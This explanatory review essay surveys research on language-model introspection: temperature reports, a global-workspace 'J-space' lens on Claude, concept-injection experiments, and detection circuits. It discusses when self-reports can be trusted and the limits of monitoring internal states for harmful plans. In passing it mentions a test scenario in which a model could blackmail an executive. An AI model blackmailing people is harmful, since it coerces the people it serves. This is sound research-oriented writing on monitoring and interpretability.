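The second case concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. It did better when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and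 "quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

Song and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, he has accurately reported an internal state, and his fever helped cause the report. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer and made the same report.

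Song and colleagues also tested how reliable the temperature reports are. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Even when Song and colleagues compared only clearly low settings with clearly high ones, the models' accuracy was no better than chance. On these results, the reports often fail to meet even the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to clarify a concept and had not claimed that the reports were reliable.

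Even a model that judged its sampling temperature more accurately might be inferring it from its output, as a person can learn of a fever from a thermometer, so greater accuracy would not settle the dispute. Song and colleagues found that other models did no worse with the same text, but that doesn't prove that the first model was relying on inference. A friend who knows that you skipped lunch may judge your hunger as reliably as you do, although only you can feel it. Telling inference from direct access requires cases in which the visible evidence is misleading. The crazy sentences written at a low temperature are such cases, and there the models followed the visible evidence.

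Zakharova also concludes that, because the evidence is in the text, a model that judges temperature from a sentence can be mistaken about whose temperature it is judging, since another model might have written the sentence. Many philosophers think that introspection rules out this kind of mistake. A person may wonder whether what she feels is really hunger, but not whether she is the one feeling it. Comșa and Shanahan themselves point out that one model could receive another's conversation and continue as if it had written it. They try to reduce this problem by asking for the sentence and the report in a single response, but the report still relies on text that anyone could read.

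If Ryle was right about people, lightweight introspection may be the only kind, and the thermometer example seems odd only because people usually have more evidence about themselves than a single reading. But Song and colleagues' requirement of privileged access is more useful for monitoring an AI system, because a self-monitor without privileged access has no advantage over an outside monitor.

An experiment can stop a model from relying on its visible text by keeping that text the same throughout. In an earlier experiment on whether models can control their own activations, a model could raise an internal "morality" score just by writing about kindness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a version in which four open models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn the model received a score calculated from its activations, such as how positive they were, and its task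 was to raise the score without being told what it measured. The activations became more positive over the session, even when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets. Controlling a hidden state is harder than reporting one, so the models' failure to control theirs doesn't rule out that they could have reported it.

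## The view that a limited set of internal states is open to report

People doing mental arithmetic can report their intermediate results but not how they remembered that four times six is 24. According to global workspace theory, the difference lies in what the brain does with each piece of information. Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later worked out how neurons might implement it.

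*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the brain as having many specialised processes that run in parallel and largely in isolation, such as those that recognise faces or keep the body upright. At any moment the brain selects a small amount of information and broadcasts it to all of them. The processes that produce speech receive this broadcast, so people can put the information into words. They can't report information that stays inside a single process, however much it affects their behaviour. On this view, people do observe some of their own states, but only a few at a time.

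Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two abilities that a workspace can support. Global availability means the system can use a piece of information for many purposes, including report. Self-monitoring means it can gather information about itself, for example by detecting its own errors or judging what it doesn't know. A system might therefore report that it is thinking about France without being able to tell that it has confused France with Spain.

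In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar to a workspace had developed in Claude without anyone designing it. They looked for the internal states that the model could put into words, then tested whether it also used them for anything else. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

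### What the Jacobian lens computes

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. Slightly changing one number in the residual stream at a middle layer might slightly change each number in the stream after the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of the rates of these changes, with one entry for each pairing of a middle-layer number with a final-layer number.

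Gurnee and colleagues calculated such tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them. For layer $\ell$, the result is

$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{t'\,\geq\,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the stream after the final layer, $L$, at the same or a later position. The fraction is the Jacobian, and the angle brackets stand for the average over texts and positions.

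The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. If a prompt says "answer yes if the animal has eight legs", a representation of a spider makes the model more likely to say "yes". In most other texts it has no such effect, but it may still make the model more likely to mention spiders. The average mainly keeps this general tendency.

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then by $W_U$, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn the final stream into a score for every token:

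$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all the activations one can build by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, without subtracting any. The limit on their number is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so with enough vectors one could build almost any activation.

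The J-space is therefore a way to split each activation into a part that a few words can describe and a remainder, not a separate compartment of the network. The first part never accounts for more than about 10 per cent of the variance (the variation among activations). A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* praises the lens as a way to find useful directions but denies that it reveals separate channels for conscious-like and unconscious-like information. The reader seems right about the network's structure, because both parts of an activation use the same numbers, so any division has to lie in how the model uses those numbers.

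### Which part of an activation a report comes from

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens readout. When they replaced the Soccer vector in the activations with an equal amount of the Rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether the rest of an activation could do the same job. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gave a concept vector, and its J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7 per cent of its variance. When both parts were scaled to the same strength, swapping one concept's J-space component for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the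 remainders. Even this smaller effect seems to have depended on the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

This result follows partly from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so changing an activation along those directions should change the output. The critical essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects to basing the whole study on representations the model can verbalise.

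Tests in which the model uses a concept without saying it are more informative. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the prompt about webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran 90 prompts of this kind, again splitting a fuller representation of the unspoken concept into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent with the J-space values held fixed. The definition of the lens does not guarantee this result, because the spider vector reflects a tendency to say "spider", not "8". They also checked that the vector did not simply contain the answer. Swapping the unspoken concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model had apparently used the concept before it computed the number.

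A single vector can serve several purposes, as expected of a broadcast. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, and none of the 48 between numbers did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that the lens misses.

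Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of Lindsey's concept injection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the message. In most trials the model reported the injected concept. It did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it identified the thought. The non-J-space part of a concept vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

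The model would have named something even without an injection. When the researchers injected nothing but made its reply begin with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had also shown while the model was reading the question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the J-space affects which concept the model names, but weaker evidence that the model can detect an injection.

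The reports also depend on attention heads, which copy information between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of heads in the relevant layers that relay J-space content most selectively. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

### Processing that a report does not normally reach

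A model that continues a passage with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how many characters it has used, or it will break the line in the wrong place. Gurnee and colleagues used this ability to test whether a model can rely on information that isn't in its J-space. They gave the model short passages and three different tasks. In some runs they also changed every lens value in the forties to the corresponding value in the sixties. For one passage, the results were as follows:

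| Task | Count in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | absent | line breaks at about the right column | same line break |
| State the length of a line | present at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | present at more positions | F | S |

Ten other passages showed the same pattern. In the first task, the model must have represented the length in some form, since it broke the line correctly, but no number appeared in the J-space and changing the J-space made no difference. When a question required the number, the number appeared in the J-space and determined the answer, even in the third task, where the model never wrote a number.

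A model's failure to mention a quantity is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it. Asking about the quantity can make it available to report, but also changes what is in the J-space. A correct answer of "46" shows that the model can produce the count on request, but not that the count was open to report before the question, or that the line-breaking process uses the same copy of the count as the answer does. After the change, the model gave a length of 65 in one task but still broke the line at the original column in another. A report could likewise be wrong about a process that is working perfectly, or correct about one that has failed.

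Conversely, information can appear in the J-space when the task doesn't depend on it. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" made the model call the passage French and give "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But even after the swap, the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. So the model may not be using a concept in the readout for its current task.

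The same distinction between results and methods appears in arithmetic. As Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model's top answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The model is in much the same position as a person doing mental arithmetic. This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the school method when researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59. Dehaene and Naccache make this connection but say the evidence is still insufficient. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether a suitable question could bring the method into the J-space, as one did with the character count.

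To find out what the J-space is needed for in general, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. When the range was wide, performance fell to nearly zero on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. The model still answered multiple-choice knowledge questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative almost as well as before. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes the result as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too sweeping, since performance on several other tasks only dropped below that of a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. If so, a written chain of thought moves some of the information in the J-space into readable text.

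### How much this resembles a brain's workspace

A brain's workspace has limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing may fail to see a person in a gorilla costume. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 J-lens vectors active at a time, but many of these corresponded to related words for a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including ones it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to hold the category rather than the individual animals, and a few colour words cleared the animals from it.

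Information also enters the brain's workspace abruptly, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away. They discussed the study with Lindsey while it was still under way, and the first draft of their commentary pointed out that the study had not demonstrated ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model tokens that were numerical blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. This also happened outside the J-space, though less sharply, so it isn't unique to the proposed workspace. Dehaene and Naccache still think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

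Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of recurrence as a key difference between a language model and the brain. In the brain, signals travel back to earlier areas and can keep a thought active without new input. In a language model, signals can't return to earlier layers while the model processes a token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for a loop, and that a model also creates a loop when it writes a token and then reads it. But this second loop has to pass through the text, which holds far less information than the activations. They also note that Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own experiences, and they urge caution about comparing it with a human mind. Whether any of this involves subjective experience is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace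 Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), thinks global workspace theory can't settle it.

### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an approximate and incomplete tool. It has one vector per token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to name. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, the idea of blackmail appeared only as the fragment "black". An experimental variant that used whole words recovered "blackmail", but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. Even with the right words, a list of active concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they fit together.

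Some readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either the early layers contain nothing the model could report, or they hold reportable content in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes information to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. A state's absence from the readout therefore doesn't show that it is closed to report. For the same reason, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space would catch every harmful plan. A plan might have no single-token name, or training might have made a harmful behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the J-space, as line breaking does.

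Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but Gurnee and colleagues released code that works on other models. Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by Dehaene and Naccache, and another is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. The third, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the website Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks make it less likely that the lens works only on Claude, but they don't cover the full set of experiments.

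### Signs of self-monitoring

Most of the concepts in these experiments, such as spiders and France, concern the outside world. A model that can report them has global availability in Dehaene and Naccache's sense, but self-monitoring requires information about the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues found possible examples of such information by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version before post-training.

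In one experiment, the base and post-trained versions of a model were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept nearly always appeared in their J-space. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. This looks like a model noticing its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues call the interpretation speculative, and they did not show that the failure caused these words to appear. The words might appear because people often fail to follow such an instruction, whether or not the model had failed.

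In another experiment, researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with a choice of the other one. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared in the J-space, much more strongly than in the base model or after a choice that matched the model's preference. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the outcome it had not preferred, and it never argued for the one it had. Dehaene and Naccache describe findings of this kind as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. But if "BUT" does represent an objection, the model left it out of its reply even though it was in a form the model could have reported.

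## Whether AI reports depend on the internal states they describe

Most of the J-space experiments start with something a researcher can read in a model's activations. Researchers can also start with the model's report and test what it depends on. If a model reports that it is thinking about bread, the report might come from a state inside the model, or it might just be a plausible reply to the question. The inference view holds that a model's reports about its states draw only on what an outsider could also use, the text and general knowledge, while the limited-access view holds that some internal states affect the reports directly. Researchers can test these views by planting a state in the model and checking whether its reports change.

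### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey treats a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
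3. **Internality.** The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread may notice this after a few sentences, but so would any reader.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its own state before or while it reports that state, instead of turning the state straight into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any case, and continue with "love" because that is now the most likely word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word.

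Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes", so that answer requires a further step. He regards this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation but doesn't claim to have found one.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 random words, such as "bread", using the same method as Gurnee and colleagues. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added a vector to the model's activations from just before the question through the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

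Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models (those Anthropic had released) claimed to detect one. This suggests that false alarms are rare but does not prove that they never happen, because a model with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of giving none in 100 trials.

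In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had written anything that revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output, the way models seem to infer their temperature.

To check whether the vectors simply make the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". It said "yes" no more often than before. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection because doing so gives it a way to bring up the injected concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 per cent.

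Most trials failed, however. The model usually didn't report weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model reported no injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

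The 20 per cent figure counts only trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) scores detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither gave a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama 50.

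When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then make up an answer. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who give plausible but mistaken reasons for their choices.

Part of their argument is weaker than it looks. They reason that models with some access to the content would make wrong guesses related to the injected concept. But their grading instructions counted related words, such as "cold" for "snow", as correct, so the wrong guesses were unrelated by definition.

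Lederman and Mahowald's other experiments are more convincing. In one, they edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." when the researcher explained the procedure. At one layer, this raised how often Qwen correctly named the concept from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. Its detection rate rose less, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent at the layer with the largest rise. In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle layers or later.

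Qwen's correct names also came later in its replies than its wrong guesses, after about 43 words on average compared with about 12 at one of the layers tested. A likely explanation is that a model tends to drift toward an injected concept as it writes, whether or not it has recognised it. If so, some correct names are like "love" in Lindsey's example, and his 20 per cent may include trials in which the model detected an injection but did not recognise its content.

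Some of the detections may not be real either. While injecting concepts, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions with the same kind of introduction as the question about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time that it had hands it could feel, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Injections evidently make the model readier to accept strange claims when the prompt prepares it for them. Lindsey's unrelated questions did not prepare the model in this way. But at the same setting, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so this bias doesn't seem to explain all the detections.

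Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript involving another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At other layers it said "yes" much less often about the other model, and an earlier version of their paper presented this gap as evidence of direct access. They then wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, and its detection rate fell too, so prompt length seems to have caused much of the gap. A smaller gap often remained with a short prompt about another model, but they say they are now less confident in their original conclusion.

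### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the process that produces these detections in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They used a tool that breaks down the work of each MLP into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to particular kinds of content. They found two groups of features that seem to work together:

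1. **Evidence carriers** are mostly in the layers just after the injection, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes the activations further in a particular direction. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections.
2. **Gates** are in later layers and push the model toward answering "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything. The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "yes".

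To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts while holding the 200 top-ranked gates at their no-injection levels. The detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they instead set the gates to their injection levels without injecting a concept, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

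A simple bias toward "yes" doesn't explain these results well. Macar and colleagues tested the differences between the vectors for pairs of detectable concepts, and in 23.3 per cent of pairs, both the difference and its opposite triggered detection. This could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction in the activations. The researchers also ruled out vector length as the reason the model detects some concepts and not others.

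The circuit helps to explain why a model can detect an injected concept without being able to name it. Many different carriers act on the same gates, so the gates signal only that something is unusual, not which concept caused it. Naming seems to depend on largely separate processes in later layers. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection and had it name the concept, resetting the gates reduced its success rate only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

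### How training creates and hides the ability

Before post-training, Gemma's outputs report an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not one has occurred, so the reports don't indicate whether there was an injection. Lindsey found a similar pattern in Anthropic's base models.

Macar and colleagues traced the change using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Training on example answers did not produce reliable detection, which appeared only after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. In a smaller experiment, after DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model claimed detections 14.4 percentage points more often with an injection than without one. After training on the better answers alone, it claimed detections more often without an injection.

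The comparison between answers therefore seems to matter, but Macar and colleagues don't know why. The effect didn't require training data on any particular subject.

Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. They used a weaker injection for this comparison, so the detection rate for the ordinary post-trained model is lower than in the gate experiment:

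| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims a detection after an injection | Claims a detection without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Post-trained | 10.8% | 0% |
| Post-trained, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The model's rate of both detecting an injection and naming it correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in an experiment with injections in half the trials, because injections are rare in ordinary use and most alarms would be false.

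A single vector that the researchers trained did better, raising detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

### Can models tell an injection from a strange prompt?

A model might detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual in exactly the trials where the activations had been changed, so we can't tell from his results which of the two the model was reporting. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations.

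When they could choose only between an injected thought and nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections. This is not very strong evidence against them, because a prompt saying that a model is obsessed with apples gives it some reason to report an unusual thought, and "injection" was the only way to do so.

Singh and colleagues then added a third choice, manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that someone had changed its activations, while Qwen usually chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B, in which Macar and colleagues found the gates, also failed. These failures are harder to explain away because the correct answer was now available. But a model could have recognised the gaslight trials from the prompt alone, so the failures may reflect a poor grasp of the task as well as a lack of introspection.

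Models can also distinguish an injected concept from their input. When Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while a model processed an unrelated sentence, every model could both copy the sentence and report the word at rates above chance. An injected concept is therefore not simply hallucinated text, although the models in Singh and colleagues' experiment could not identify the source of an unusual state.

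### Is the demand for second-order computation fair?

Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, in which one of the model's internal states represents something about another. It isn't enough for one state to affect another, because every layer of a network responds to earlier states. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its hidden states, but nobody would call that introspection.

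They don't offer a direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they suggest some signs. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it as information about its own processing, for example by becoming more cautious. And the state should track the abnormality itself, not just something that usually accompanies it, such as unusually large activations.

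These seem reasonable requirements for introspection in the inner-sense tradition. But Singh and colleagues accept that the gaslight experiment doesn't test for them. A model could represent its own states without identifying what caused them, and it could also identify the cause by some simpler method.

The circuit in Gemma has some of these signs. It responds to many different concepts, and the length of the vector doesn't explain its successes. But many of the gates are features active in negative answers generally, which suggests that they belong to an ordinary mechanism for saying "no". Macar and colleagues did not show that the model uses these gates to monitor its own processing outside this task.

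An alarm doesn't need second-order computation. A smoke detector is useful even though it doesn't represent smoke as smoke. But if it responds only to heat, it will miss a smouldering fire. It is therefore useful to test whether a model's reports respond to a fault itself or only to its usual signs, even for someone who doesn't care whether the model introspects.

### Why smaller models may report nothing

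Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no sign that they could report changes to their own processing. While a model worked on questions from standard benchmarks, Ferrara altered some of its activations, for instance by setting them to zero, rescaling them or adding noise. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked this without having altered anything.

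The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about 0.5007.

The activations did contain the information, though. In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, simple classifiers that read the activations recognised altered runs with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy, and they made no errors on test data from later layers. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to report such changes. In tests with directions it had not seen in training, it answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

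We would expect this on the limited-access view. A model's activations can contain information that the model can't report, such as the character count in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it broke lines at the right width. Training can apparently enable a model to draw on such information in its reports.

Sometimes a model's processing reflects a change to its activations even though its answer does not. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations. Its confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with a score of 0.647. Similarly, when the larger models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. Later layers suppressed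 this preference before the model answered.

Ferrara's result doesn't contradict the positive ones. Ferrara tested smaller models, and zeroing or scaling activations may be harder to detect than adding a concept. The models also had to answer in a fixed data format, which may have affected the result. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, so the average may be close to 0.5 partly because models kept repeating one answer.

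### States that nobody planted

There is good evidence that some models' answers about planted concepts depend on an internal signal that an outsider can't read in the text. The evidence is thinner for states that arise naturally. Researchers didn't plant these states, so they need another way to find out the right answer.

In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues used a model's own activations to label sentences about moral and immoral actions. They gave the model labelled examples, then asked it to label new sentences. Models did better than chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations.

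But a model could also succeed by noticing what the sentences have in common. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of the words before its layers had processed them. These classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy for one kind of label. When Singh and colleagues removed the connection between another kind of label and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

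They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had asked models to predict how strongly they favoured what they had learned in training over false information in the prompt. A classifier that saw only the names of the two things involved, such as France and Rome, did about as well as Llama 3 70B or better. The models could therefore have succeeded without privileged access. This doesn't prove that they did, but it removes the reason to think they used such access.

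Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models can control their activations. They adapted their method from neurofeedback, in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without being told which pattern of brain activity makes it grow. But the examples shown to the language model revealed what it was supposed to change. Even when the researchers replaced its reply with a fixed sentence, the model might still have been planning to write something kind, for example, and its activations could have reflected that plan.

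The fixed-sentence experiment in *In-Context Neurofeedback* removed these clues, and 45 of its 120 comparisons showed a small but statistically significant effect in the right direction. These included 24 of the 40 comparisons for the positivity of film reviews, but only 8 of the 40 for whether a statement was true. The larger of two Qwen models showed this effect less often than the smaller one.

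Models control their internal states better when the prompt tells them which state to change. Lindsey asked models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and every model he tested represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. The neurofeedback task is harder because the model first has to discover which of its states the score measures.

In an experiment closer to ordinary self-monitoring, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the earlier activations.

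The model had not chosen the word in either case, so a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. The best layer for this effect also differed from the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms and that a model may be good at one but poor at the other.

A model's report of its own choice can also depend on the internal state it describes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the state representing the sport Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen with one representing another sport, the model named the new sport. But naming a sport may only require turning a state into a word, whereas noticing a fault requires recognising that something is wrong.

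A model monitoring itself in ordinary use would have to notice changes in its internal states without being told what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said "yes" 42 per cent of the time when a concept had been injected into its activations and 20 per cent of the time when none had, but only 2 of its 50 replies after an injection suggested that it was aware of the concept. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen3-235B detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when the prompt did not mention that an injection was possible.

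## Whether a model can know tendencies that no single run shows

A concept planted in a model's activations is present there while the model answers a question about it, but a disposition is harder to find. If a model recommends the riskier of two investments in 70 per cent of conversations, each conversation contains only one recommendation, and the 70 per cent rate appears only across many conversations. Similarly, the preference for the stockings on the right appeared only across many shoppers.

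Yet for a single model, dispositions are usually the system-level properties that matter most. A developer deciding whether to release a coding model cares more about how often it will insert a vulnerability over millions of answers, including answers to untested prompts, than about what is active inside it during one answer.

A model could describe its own disposition correctly in at least three ways:

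1. **Stored facts.** Training may have left a description of the model in its weights. This is probably how GPT-4o can say that OpenAI made it.
2. **Simulation.** The model may work out internally what it would do in a given situation, then report on the result.
3. **General knowledge.** The model may rely on what it has learned about chatbots or people, for example that assistants tend to agree with their users.

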